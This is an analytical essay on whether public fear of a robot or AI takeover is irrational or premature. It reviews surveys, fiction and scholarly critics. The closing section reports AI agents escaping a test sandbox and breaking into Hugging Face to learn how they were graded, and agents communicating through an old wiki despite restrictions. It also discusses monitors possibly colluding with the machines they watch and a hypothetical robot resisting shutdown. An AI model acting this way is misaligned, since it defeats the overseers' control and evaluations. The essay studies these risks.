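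In conversation, people confuse the fear of depending on robots with the fear of being ruled by them. The scale has a separate statement for each fear, but both count towards the same subscale, for negative attitudes towards the social influence of robots, along with a statement about robots being a bad influence on children. A person who dreads dependence but finds the idea of robot rule silly can therefore get the same score as a person with the opposite opinions. Researchers who want to know which fear people have must look at the answers to the individual statements, but most publish only the total.

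Nomura's Japanese respondents who worried about depending on robots also tended to expect robots to dominate society. Similarly, the Canadians in 1971 who thought computers would take over also tended to complain of becoming numbers. A general dislike of the machines could explain both patterns.

A newer questionnaire separates fear of revolt from other anxieties about AI. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults between July and October 2024. They took 63 statements from existing scales, reworded them to refer to AI, and found that the answers fell into nine groups. Two groups cover confidence in using technology and interest in learning about AI. The other seven are anxieties, including fear of losing one's job, "technoparanoia" about surveillance and misuse, and "cybernetic revolt fear", which covers AI systems acting autonomously or dominating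 people. The researchers derived the nine groups from the answers of 806 respondents and confirmed that they also fitted those of the remaining 345.

Answers to the statements about revolt formed a separate group from answers about jobs or surveillance, so these respondents could apparently tell a machine that dominates people from people who misuse a machine. This suggests that their fear of AI was not just a vague unease or a disguised fear of bosses and governments. But the evidence is limited, because only three of the 63 statements were about revolt, and people tend to answer similarly worded statements in similar ways, which can produce a separate group even when there is no separate fear. Uğur and Dursun, who work at Sakarya University in Turkey, also found many of their respondents through mailing lists and social media, so their results may not hold for people in general.

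### Differences between countries

Earlier researchers gave the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale to Japanese, Dutch and American samples. The Japanese did not score as more positive, and on some dimensions they were more negative, despite the popular belief that the Japanese love robots while people in the West fear them. Syrdal and colleagues discuss a version of this belief from the researcher Frédéric Kaplan, who argued that Western cultures treat making a humanlike machine as a transgression and that Japan has no such taboo. Because Nomura's team built the scale from Japanese people's remarks, it might not measure the same thing elsewhere, so Syrdal and colleagues started again with open questions in two countries.

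Japanese respondents were more worried than British ones. Only 29% of the Japanese expressed no negative feeling about humanoid robots, compared with 52% of the British. About 38% of the Japanese mentioned harm to people's minds or social lives, compared with 13% of the British. The two groups also objected to different jobs for robots. When asked what robots should not do, 71% of British answers were about work that seemed to need human qualities, such as caring or making decisions, while 59% of Japanese answers were about other things, such as crime and war.

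Recruitment could explain part of this. In Britain, people who had already taken part in experiments with robots passed the questionnaire to friends and colleagues, so the respondents may have been unusually fond of robots. Most of the Japanese respondents were students who filled it in after a lecture. The study is still some evidence against the view that fear of artificial beings is peculiar to Western culture. In both countries, more than half of the respondents said their impressions of robots came only from fiction.

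More recent surveys contrast rich countries with poorer ones rather than West with East. In Ipsos's 32-country survey for 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Gallup has named this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) explains that wealthy countries where many people use AI every day tended to be more fearful about the future. In Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans said AI's current impact on society was negative, 10% said it was positive, and most called it mixed.

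It may not be much of a paradox, because people in rich countries have more to lose from a disruption and are more likely to hold the office jobs that AI can do. A comparison of countries also can't show that the individuals who use AI are the ones who fear it.

### Whether the fear comes from ignorance

There is little evidence that the people who use AI most fear it least, as one would expect if the fear came from not understanding it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of people who use AI daily are worried about it. Uğur and Dursun found that users scored higher than non-users on general anxiety about AI and on technoparanoia, though the differences were small. A randomly chosen user would be more anxious than a randomly chosen non-user about 55% to 58% of the time. They do not highlight a difference in fear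 of revolt. Using AI seems to make people a little more nervous about what others will do with it, but its effect on the fear of takeover is unclear.

Many people understand AI poorly. In 2019 Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a representative survey of the British public in which 42% could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought it meant robots. They also described to respondents eight common stories about the future of AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Only two, in which AI made life easier or longer, aroused more excitement than concern. People who disliked the other two hopeful stories cannot simply have been reacting to tales of killer machines.

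Ignorance can also make people less afraid than they should be. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under half of respondents correctly said that AI can deceive people. Those who got this wrong were missing a reason for concern.

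Some of what people tell pollsters about AI has little to do with AI. In late 2024, according to Rutgers University, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. Since both parties had been living with the same technology, the most likely explanation is the change of president, which would mean that many respondents were rating the people in charge of AI.

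A better way to test the role of ignorance is to give people information and see whether their fear changes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did something like this at a public event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might grasp human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

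For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees before and after the event how probable it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording is closer to takeover than that of any of the polls, since it includes a future in which people survive but lose power for good. They asked respondents to assume that nobody outside the AI companies would do much to impede the companies. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered both times.

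Respondents chose between seven ranges of probability, and the median answer moved up by only one range, from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 89 respondents, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The average rose by about six points.

People who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Before the event, people who knew little had given much the same estimates as people who knew a lot. These results do not fit the idea that ignorance causes the fear. If it did, the newcomers should have started out more afraid and calmed down as they learned.

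The survey does not show that learning about AI makes people fear it, because the audience learned about AI mainly from one of the two researchers, who had written a book saying that it will kill everyone. Newcomers might have become less afraid after an hour with a good sceptic. Although the survey was anonymous, they may also have given the answer that seemed polite after the talk, and nobody checked whether they still believed it a month later.

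The audience members were also very unusual, so the survey of them is poor evidence of what the public thinks, though it is good evidence that an hour of argument can shift people's estimates. They had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When YouGov put the same statement to American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates only about 40% did. AI researchers gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question about probability in 2023.

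### Whether the fear changes what people do

In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Even among voters who thought human extinction likely, about nine in ten did not choose AI, and those who did not choose it made up exactly a quarter of all voters.

Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which goes too far. They could pick only two issues, and a voter struggling to pay rent may pick the cost of living even if she is also afraid of AI. She may also see no use in voting on the issue. The Britons whom Cave and his colleagues surveyed felt they had no control over AI's development, and some blamed the power of companies and governments. Theusch, the truck driver, told his interviewer much the same thing. Still, if somebody sincerely believes that AI will probably kill her children, it is odd that she doesn't put it in her top two. Many of the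 27% probably didn't hold the belief firmly, and gave the answer that seemed right when a pollster asked about something they had hardly considered.

The fear shows up more clearly when pollsters ask about policy. About 48% of Politico's respondents wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI, and 31% wanted it to continue. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. That is more than the 73% who were concerned about human survival, so at least some supporters of the standards had other reasons, perhaps jobs or privacy.

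Fear of robots shows up least in what people buy and use. In 2023 Federico Cugurullo and Ransford Acheampong published a survey of 1,233 adults about driverless cars. They found that people were largely afraid of cars driven by AI but still willing to start using them as soon as possible. The researchers attributed this to people weighing their fear against the large benefits they expected for themselves and their cities.

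The fear may still be deep, since people do many things that frighten them, such as flying and having surgery, when they think the benefit is worth it. The fear in this study is also mostly a fear of crashing, which a passenger can avoid by staying out of the car. Staying out of the car would not protect anyone from a takeover, so a person who seriously fears that machines will one day rule the world has no particular reason to refuse a ride in a driverless car.

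## The view that the fear is irrational

Some writers trace the fear of a robot takeover to old stories, guilt, or mistakes about what computers are. They conclude that we can learn more about people than about machines from this fear.

### Asimov's answer to Frankenstein

In 1940 Isaac Asimov, then 20, had grown tired of stories in which a robot destroys its maker, and he decided to write a different kind. *A Question of Responsibility* quotes his recollection: "My robots were machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers." Eando Binder had already begun a series about a sympathetic robot in 1939 with the story "I, Robot". Asimov's publisher later reused that title against Asimov's wishes, according to Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022).

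Asimov attributed the Frankenstein complex to Mary Shelley's story and its many imitations, which appealed to an older suspicion that some knowledge is too dangerous to have. He considered the fear irrational because a robot is an artifact like any other, and people know how to make artifacts safe, as they do by putting handles on knives, banisters on stairs and safety valves on pressure cookers.

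Asimov's safeguards for robots were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he worked out with his editor, John W. Campbell. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Asimov imagined engineers building the laws so deeply into a robot's brain that it could not even consider breaking them. Anyone who feared a takeover by such robots would be confused. Clarke (1993) points out in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that a robot bound by these laws would apparently have to dismantle itself on request.

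Barthelmess and Furbach (2014), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, think Asimov's motive was sound but object that his laws imply that robots are dangerous in general, since their makers need the laws for protection. Asimov could have accepted this, because stairs are dangerous too. But his argument would then depend entirely on whether the safeguards work, since refusing to climb stairs is unreasonable if the banister is sturdy but not if it is rotten.

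Clarke treated Asimov's stories as thought experiments on this question and found that the laws worked badly. In one story, a robot ordered to pull a bar "firmly" is so strong that it bends the bar and ruins an experiment. In another, a robot that can read minds counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. In the most worrying story, robots discuss whose orders they should obey. They settle on whichever human being is fittest in mind, character and knowledge, decide to ignore bodily shape, and conclude that the fittest human being around is one of themselves. People are then no longer in charge, even though the robots haven't broken any of the laws.

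Asimov needed things to go wrong for his plots, so his stories can't prove that real safeguards would fail. But they do make it doubtful that a few rules in ordinary words would be enough.

### What roboticists told McCauley

Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, argued in 2007, as Asimov had, that the public's fear of robots was unfounded. He thought this fear would be the greatest obstacle to intelligent robots. He had learned that Asimov expected engineers to build the Three Laws of Robotics into real robots, so he emailed a handful of researchers to ask whether they could. *The 3 Laws of Robotics*, a University of Memphis paper, quotes five of the replies in full.

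David Bourne of Carnegie Mellon University answered that nobody can be certain whether an instruction will drive a robot through a human being. The robot should look before it moves its arm, but it may fail to see the danger, and looking is itself an action with consequences. Doug Blank of Bryn Mawr College wrote that most robots could not even recognize a person, the easiest thing the laws required. They would also have to understand harm and predict the results of each possible action. Blank thought that a robot clever enough to do all this probably wouldn't run on simple rules, and that wiring the laws into it would be like using brain surgery to stop people from committing crimes.

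James Kuffner, also at Carnegie Mellon, asked how anyone would write "come to harm" in code. Maja Mataric of the University of Southern California reported that robotics textbooks leave out Asimov's laws, although she thought roboticists shared the spirit of those laws.

Aaron Sloman of the University of Birmingham called Asimov's laws of robotics "pretty silly" and a form of racialism. If a robot is as intelligent as a person and has as many friends and dependants, he wrote, it should live under the same ethics as everybody else. He also thought the public's fear was misplaced, because intelligent machines were very unlikely to treat people worse than people already treat each other. The more intelligent the machines were, he argued, the less they would engage in religious intolerance, nationalism, greed or sadism.

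Sloman gives a good reason to fear people, but this doesn't make machines safe. A machine could do terrible harm without hatred, as a bursting dam does. Sloman himself compared the designers of robots to the designers of dams, weapons and nuclear plants. He expected most threats from robots to stay tiny by comparison for the foreseeable future, partly because progress in AI was so hard, a reason that has become much weaker since he wrote.

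McCauley accepted that Asimov's laws were impractical as written. He still argued that robots would not rebel, and he asked roboticists to hold themselves to something like the Hippocratic oath, in the spirit of the laws. This is a much weaker safeguard than the laws Asimov imagined, which would protect people from a robot whatever its owner wanted. An oath works only if everybody who builds robots takes and keeps it.

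Part of the difficulty Blank described has gone away. Software now recognizes people easily and can discuss at length what counts as harm. But engineers still can't understand a large neural network well enough to write a law into it, so nobody can yet give the public the guarantee that was supposed to make its fear unreasonable.

Asimov wrote his laws of robotics partly to calm people down, but Open Forum's *Could Asimov's laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* calls them one of the most interesting attempts to regulate AI while warning that the world may be heading for "some kind of 'Chernobyl moment'".

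### Robots as pictures of ourselves

Asimov thought people learned the fear from stories. Michael Szollosy, a researcher at the University of Sheffield with a background in literature, film and psychoanalysis, thinks people were already afraid of themselves and the stories show that fear. In *Freud, Frankenstein and our fear of robots* (2016), he starts by noting that hardly anyone fears the robots in university laboratories. People fear the Terminator, and newspapers encourage them by comparing almost any new device to it, including an artificial limb and a bionic ear. One British newspaper reported in a headline that a robot vacuum cleaner had "attacked" a South Korean housewife's hair.

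Szollosy's explanation relies on projection, an idea from Freud that later psychoanalysts developed. A person who cannot bear some part of himself, such as his own violence, imagines that it belongs to somebody else. He can then think of himself as good, but the other person now seems violent and out to get him. Szollosy gives racism as an example, since racists often accuse their victims of the hatred they feel themselves.

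Szollosy believes that people project onto robots both the old human impulse to dominate and destroy and the cold reason they have feared in themselves since science and industry began to govern their lives. When Karel Čapek's robots first appeared on stage, Europeans had just seen work, and then killing, industrialized on an enormous scale. In Szollosy's view, robots frighten people because people suspect that they are becoming empty and mechanical too.

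Szollosy's evidence is the shape of robots in films. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, wrote that two-legged robots with guns would be about the least efficient way for a superior intelligence to wipe out humanity. Szollosy concludes that film robots look like people because they represent people. A simpler explanation is that actors have to play them and audiences like an enemy they can see. Armstrong's remark comes from a book warning about machine intelligence, where it suggests that films are a poor guide to what a dangerous machine would look like.

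Szollosy's theory is also hard to disprove. In his account, people who imagine murderous robots are projecting their bad qualities, and he adds in a footnote that people who imagine helpful robots are projecting their good ones. This may be true, but because the theory fits both outcomes, it can't explain why people fear robots more in one decade or country than in another.

Szollosy says that the monsters are not real, but also that anxieties are rarely useless and that engineers should study them to learn how the public might receive their inventions. His theory is about robots in popular culture, so it hardly applies to someone who has never enjoyed science fiction and worries because the head of an AI company said she should.

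### Heffernan on fiction and guilt

By 2023, some of the most prominent people voicing the fear were AI researchers. In May of that year, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to invent modern AI, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it too. These people understood how computers work, as a newspaper reader might not, but Heffernan (2023) argues in *Orga is not Mecha* that they were confused about how fiction works.

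Teresa Heffernan, who writes on literature and technology, traces the idea that machines will take over to Alan Turing. In 1951 Turing wrote that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. The novel is a satire whose characters destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a cut-off they choose after arguing for years over whether to spare a mangle, a hand-cranked laundry wringer. Butler explained in a later preface that he was showing how a misused analogy can seem convincing. Heffernan argues that Turing mistook a joke about evolving machines for a forecast, and that AI researchers have made the same mistake ever since.

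Heffernan describes how fiction and research influence each other. Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and Marvin Minsky when he made *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the film's murderous computer, HAL, then became a goal for researchers. She prefers *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a later film that Kubrick planned and Steven Spielberg directed. In it, a robot boy hears the story of Pinocchio, insists that stories are real, and sets off to find the fairy who can turn him into a child.

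Turing's argument, good or bad, didn't depend on the novel he mentioned, Butler's *Erewhon*. In the passage Heffernan quotes, Turing reasons that thinking machines would soon surpass people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He mentions Butler only after this, as a comparison.

Ideas from novels sometimes turn out to be right, too. H. G. Wells published a novel about atomic bombs in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction that makes such bombs possible. He had taken the fiction literally, and people were right to worry about the bombs that followed.

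Heffernan's other argument is about guilt. The AI industry uses enormous resources, damages the environment and treats people as raw material, and its leaders can't admit this to themselves. She thinks that those who sincerely fear AI have unconsciously put a rogue machine in the place of the harm they are doing. Hinton has said that there are very few examples of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. Heffernan replies that he regards manipulation and violence as signs of intelligence because that is how people have treated nature, and that he then attributes the same behaviour to machines. (She also complains that the fear distracts from present harms, which is a separate point about priorities.)

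This can't be the whole explanation, because most people who fear AI have never worked in the industry and have little to feel guilty about. In the October 2026 poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos, Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction from AI. Her theory might suggest the reverse, because Democrats are much readier to admit that industry is damaging the climate and so should have less need of a substitute. Heffernan was writing about the industry's leaders, though, and they may be different. She supports her account of their unconscious minds mainly with their public statements and a general history of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology. Even if she is right about their guilt, Hinton's motives don't determine whether his remark about intelligence and control is a good argument.

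### Three errors about one program

Deborah Johnson, of the University of Virginia, and Mario Verdicchio, of the University of Bergamo, make a more direct argument, explaining what is wrong with the fear as well as where it comes from. In *AI Anxiety*, they blame it on three errors: ignoring the part people play, confusing the autonomy of machines with that of people, and misunderstanding how technology develops. They use a program that buys shares as an example.

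On its own, a stock-trading program is only lines of code. It affects the world because people have connected it to a stock exchange, keep the computers running and agree to treat its output as a purchase. Johnson and Verdicchio call forgetting these people "sociotechnical blindness". They compare stories about machines that carry on without humanity to a stock exchange where bots keep trading even though nobody wants money any more and there are no companies behind the shares.

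In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) explain autonomy with a program that buys shares in the best company, by criteria its designers have fixed. Suppose two companies tie. One version of the program asks its owner to choose. Another generates a random number from 0 to 9 and buys from one company if the number is 4 or lower, and from the other if it is higher. The second version is more autonomous because it selects the company while it is running, without a person. It is also unpredictable, because nobody knows the exact millisecond from which it calculated the number. But it has no interests of its own, and it will never do anything except buy shares. Johnson and Verdicchio think that when ordinary people hear the word "autonomous", they imagine something with free will that might decide to disobey.

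The error about development is to imagine that descendants of this program will one day run the economy while ignoring the long series of decisions that would have to come first. People would have to pay for the research, choose what to connect the programs to, and stop checking the trades. They could decide otherwise along the way, so the nature of computation doesn't make the outcome inevitable.

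Johnson and Verdicchio's main opponent is Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro argued that it would kill a person who tried to unplug it, because nothing in its goal counts against murder, and that it would rob banks to pay for chess books and computing power. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that someone would first have to equip the robot to kill. To stab a person, it would need an arm, sensors to find the victim and software to guide the blade, none of which it needs for chess. They compare it to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner whose path across the floor is hard to predict but which certainly won't fly. They don't think learning changes this, since Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, which learned racial slurs from other users in 2016, did not learn to use internet banking.

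This was a good argument about the machines of 2017, but it is much weaker now. The chatbot could only post messages, so it did not learn internet banking. Companies now sell AI agents that operate a web browser and write and run their own programs. Such an agent is still limited by its software and hardware, as Johnson and Verdicchio say, but it can do nearly everything a person can do from a desk, including banking. Nobody has to write an instruction for each action, either. Johnson and Verdicchio allow that a machine might acquire the command to pull a trigger "indirectly by means of machine learning", in which case its designers may not know that the command is there. Whether such a machine would have any reason to resist people is a separate question.

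They also tend to discuss who is to blame for accidents when the question was how dangerous robots are. The philosopher Andreas Matthias imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping and runs into a small child. He thought that nobody could justly be held responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers should have given the dog the goal of avoiding obstacles, and they are probably right, but the child is still hurt. Designers can be responsible for accidents they failed to foresee, and people have more reason to be afraid if there are more such accidents.

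The objection about leaving people out has a similar weakness. People took part in every step of the nuclear arms race, but their involvement did not make it safer. People would also make all the decisions in a takeover by cultural reliance.

Johnson and Verdicchio accept most of this in the end. *AI Anxiety* warns that people may be tempted to release systems without adequate limits, that such systems could get out of human control, and that switching them off will become more disruptive as people depend on them more. They advise readers to "follow the humans", as investigators follow the money, and conclude that "fear and trepidation are justified". They disagree with the people they criticize mainly about whom to watch. Much of the public agrees with them on this, since Quinnipiac found more Americans worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone.

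### Just another artifact

Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime, then at the University of Edinburgh, reached a similar conclusion from a theory of ethics. They wrote in 1998, while Kevin Warwick was arguing with other British researchers about his prediction that machines would rule. *Just Another Artifact* describes a 1995 workshop at Tufts University where scientists and journalists discussed how intelligent machines would inevitably decide that humanity wasn't worth supporting. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that this might not happen, someone called him "conservative".

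Bryson and Kime wanted to know how experts could come to believe that robots might take over. They start from the idea that people feel obliged to whatever they can identify with, beginning with their families. Human societies have also had to value people above animals, so people have come to define themselves by language, mathematics and reason, which animals lack. A computer has some of these abilities but none of the traits people share with animals, such as hunger or affection. Because people have mistaken reason for the essence of being human, they see the computer as one of themselves. They know that humans want power, so they assume the machine does too.

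Their counterexample is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, which contained no representation of power or human society. They also discuss the internet worm of 1988, a program that disabled many computers by taking over their processors. They write that the worm no more intended to do this than a bomb intends to destroy a city.

They still think AI has dangers, but of the same kind as those of factories, advertising, weapons and political systems, which come from careless or malevolent people. They therefore think society should take the precautions it already takes with other technology, such as regular audits. They consider the idea of a terrifying future at the mercy of machines "a trick of perspective", because people compare the far future with the present and forget the gradual change in between.

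The worm is an odd example to use to calm people, because it disabled computers around the world without having any ambition. Machines' lack of ambition is therefore not much comfort. The comparison with weapons and political systems is not reassuring either, since these have killed more people than almost anything else humans have made. A person could agree with Bryson and Kime that AI is just another artifact and still fear it as much as the hydrogen bomb.

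Gradual change is not always reassuring, as an example from Bryson and Kime's own work shows. In 1998 they praised credit card companies for using AI responsibly, because a program flagged unusual purchases and an employee then phoned the customer. *Just an Artifact*, their 2011 revision, adds that the program may now disable the card automatically, after which the customer can phone the company. In thirteen years the human check had moved from before the decision to after it. This change was sensible and did little harm, but a long series of equally sensible changes could leave people with very little control without anyone noticing a large change at any point.

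Bryson and Kime also expected experience with real AI to correct people's intuitions. They suggested that schoolchildren build AI "portraits" of themselves, so that they could tell a program from a friend as easily as they tell a painting from a friend. Far more people have experience with AI now than in 1998, but the surveys of users give little sign that this experience has calmed them.

*sci fi ai avoiding the robot rebellion* (2024), a post on a philosophy blog, makes the simpler argument that a robot rebellion is possible but much less likely than nuclear war or environmental collapse, so worrying about it is like worrying about being killed by an alligator in Maine. The post still recommends precautions, the easiest of which is not to arm the robots. However, the risk from alligators can be estimated from where they live and how many people they kill, whereas there are no past robot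 takeovers to count. The post's ranking is therefore a guess, and people who guess differently are not irrational in the way that a Maine resident who feared alligators would be.

### Whether the origin of a fear matters

Explaining where a fear comes from doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. A girl may learn to fear wild mushrooms from a fairy tale about a witch, but some wild mushrooms are deadly. To find out which, somebody has to examine the mushrooms. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief merely because of its source.

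Explaining why people hold a belief can still weaken the case for it. If people would fear robots even if robots were harmless, their fear is not evidence of danger. Asimov and Szollosy give some reason to think they would, since people told stories about murderous artificial beings long before anyone could build one. So it would be a mistake to argue that AI must be dangerous because many Americans tell pollsters it might destroy humanity. But this doesn't answer someone who gives reasons for fearing AI that don't depend on how many people share the fear.

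Writers also offer competing explanations for the fear: stories, horror at human reason, an industry's guilt and a feeling of too much kinship with machines. Several could be true of different people, but their proponents rarely say what evidence would favour one over another. Asimov's explanation has the most support, because most of the people Syrdal and colleagues questioned knew robots only from fiction. But fiction may have given them their picture of robots without making them expect a takeover, since revolt was not a prominent theme in their answers.

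Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, complains that his opponents often diagnose people who worry about AI instead of answering their arguments. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of the opponents' names for the worry and the people who have it, including "technopanic", "Terminator-like fantasies", "paranoid", "magical thinking", "Frankenstein complex", "AI anxiety" and "sociotechnical blindness".

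The complaint is fair about most of these labels, which are only insults, but much less fair about "sociotechnical blindness". Johnson and Verdicchio use that term for a specific mistake, which they explain at length. Yampolskiy's list of technical objections includes the claim that drives for self-preservation and control have to be programmed in, which is very close to what Johnson and Verdicchio say about the chess robot. That claim deserves an answer, whatever its proponents call the people who disagree.

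Yampolskiy, in turn, sorts the sceptics into types, such as people with no expertise in AI safety, professional sceptics who doubt everything, and researchers whose salaries depend on not seeing the danger. He compares the industry to tobacco companies and suggests that some people reject the idea of superintelligence because it hurts their self-esteem. He also defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, but he largely means the consensus of the AI safety community, most of whose members joined because they were already worried.

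People on either side could have a motive for their view. Yampolskiy thinks AI companies have an interest in playing the danger down, because fear leads to regulation. *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), an essay on machines in literature, argues that "certain companies and intellectuals" have an interest in stoking "Frankenstein Syndrome", because it makes their products look cleverer than they are. The essay proposes paying more attention to how stupid machines can be. That might well stop people believing in a mechanical genius, but it would leave them with a different fear, since the essay considers the poor judgement of today's machines far more dangerous than the innocent ignorance of Frankenstein's creature.

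## The view that the fear is premature

A person can accept that machines might one day take over and still think it is far too early to be afraid. Defending this view requires showing that the danger is distant and that there will be time to prepare once it comes closer, but it doesn't require tracing the fear to Frankenstein or guilt.

### Warwick, de Garis and their critics

In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and that a takeover would then be almost inevitable. He expected companies to keep automating because it was profitable, and armies to give their weapons more independence because their rivals were doing the same. The machines would not need to want power at the start. If some changed in ways that made them resist being switched off, those would be the ones that stayed on. In the blurb, the publisher promised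 robots with the brain power of cats within five years, and robots more intelligent than people in ten to fifty.

Hugo de Garis relied on Moore's law, the observation that chips become exponentially more powerful over time. He expected computer power to double every year, or grow about a thousandfold every ten years.

The British social scientist Perri 6 replied in 1999 that the idea of a machine takeover was incoherent. To take over, machines would need a vast amount of knowledge about the world, which is hard to acquire. They would also need judgement, which involves reasoning by analogy as well as by analysis. And they would have to act together, which is harder for purely rational agents than for agents who share a culture. Perri 6 thought that machines could get judgement and solidarity only by becoming full members of human society, or "machine persons". If they then gained power, they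 would do so as people do, by means that people usually consider legitimate.

Power gained legitimately can still become permanent. Elected governments, for example, have abolished elections. If machine persons came to power lawfully and nobody could ever remove them, people would have lost control for good.

Whitby and Oliver raised a different objection in *The possibility of robot domination*. They called Perri 6's argument powerful but denied that it made a takeover impossible, because purely rational robots might learn to cooperate after all. In a note to the paper, Whitby (2000) mentions computer experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The experiments suggested that some moral behaviour is entirely rational, so engineers might be able to program it. This could help them build ethical robots, but a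 takeover would also require robots that can cooperate with each other.

Whitby and Oliver opposed Warwick more firmly. They complained in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* that he kept asserting that intelligence is enough to gain power. They considered this plainly false, since the most intelligent or knowledgeable people have never ruled human societies, and they suspected that academics found the idea flattering. They were right about human politics, but the cleverest person is only a little cleverer than many others, and Warwick was imagining a much larger gap. A gap that large can confer power, as it does for people, who are weaker than chimpanzees but keep them in zoos.

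They also thought that almost every writer on the subject had forgotten about motive. Gaining power over people would take robots a great deal of effort, and nobody had explained why they would bother. A malevolent person might program them to want it, but that would be the familiar problem of human malevolence. (Steve Omohundro and others have since replied that power is useful for almost any goal.)

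Finally, Whitby and Oliver thought a takeover improbable as well as avoidable, mainly because they believed people would have to make and enforce a fairly large number of clearly mistaken choices before machines could dominate them. They declined to discuss how likely the necessary technology was, except to say that AI in 2000 was "very distant" from what Warwick and de Garis had in mind. Their case against inevitability is convincing, but an event can be quite likely without being inevitable, and their claim that a takeover is improbable depends on people behaving sensibly.

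### Chess, and how to avoid playing it

Whitby and Oliver meant their chess analogy to describe how believers in an inevitable takeover see the future. In this view, robots have the initiative and people can never win it back. The robots might slowly build up their position until people resign, or they might win by a sudden trick, since a machine that could pass for a person in conversation would have to be good at deception.

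*A metaphor* also objects to this picture because chess is a closed world, in which nothing outside the board matters, and both players want to play. Real life is different, so Whitby and Oliver advised people not to connect machines to the world without good reason and confidence, not to let the outcome depend on one particular type of intelligence, and not to give machines any need or desire to start playing.

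Some differences between chess and the real world are not reassuring, though. A chess computer can't win by acting outside the game, but a machine in the real world might. The real world is more open-ended than chess, which makes a takeover less certain but also harder to foresee.

*How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* treats the problem as crime prevention, with the aim of denying machines the motive, means and opportunity. Whitby and Oliver recommended failsafe mechanisms, "buddy systems", ethical programming and, perhaps most importantly, leaving final decisions to humans. They saw no reason why people would fail to adopt these measures, because they thought most people in power had "the right stuff".

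They also wanted to limit how widespread intelligent machines became. They thought governments that required citizens to use a technology deserved close scrutiny, and joked that one of the best ways to make sure you always had it with you was to have it implanted, as Warwick had. When they first presented the paper, somebody objected that homes were already full of electric motors, which hadn't taken over. Whitby answered that motors can't run new software or communicate with each other, and that machines that can do both might spread into new roles very quickly.

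By 2026 companies and governments had adopted some of this advice. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States and China agreed in November 2024 that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be delegated to AI. This keeps people in charge where it matters most, but it covers only one kind of decision. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have said how powerful a model must be before they take extra care, but they have no common benchmark. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also promised outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which would allow real scrutiny if the companies keep the promise.

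The record on failsafes is much worse. In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its agents could hack. It switched off the agents' usual safeguards, which was reasonable for such a test, and put the agents in an environment that should have had no internet access. Hundreds of them got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods would have prevented this. OpenAI unintentionally broke Whitby and Oliver's rule about connecting machines to the world.

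Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. This bears on Perri 6's argument because the agents acted together without becoming members of human society. It is also a problem for buddy systems, if those are machines that watch other machines, because the monitor might cooperate with the machine it watches. These agents weren't acting as monitors, though, so the incident only hints at this problem.

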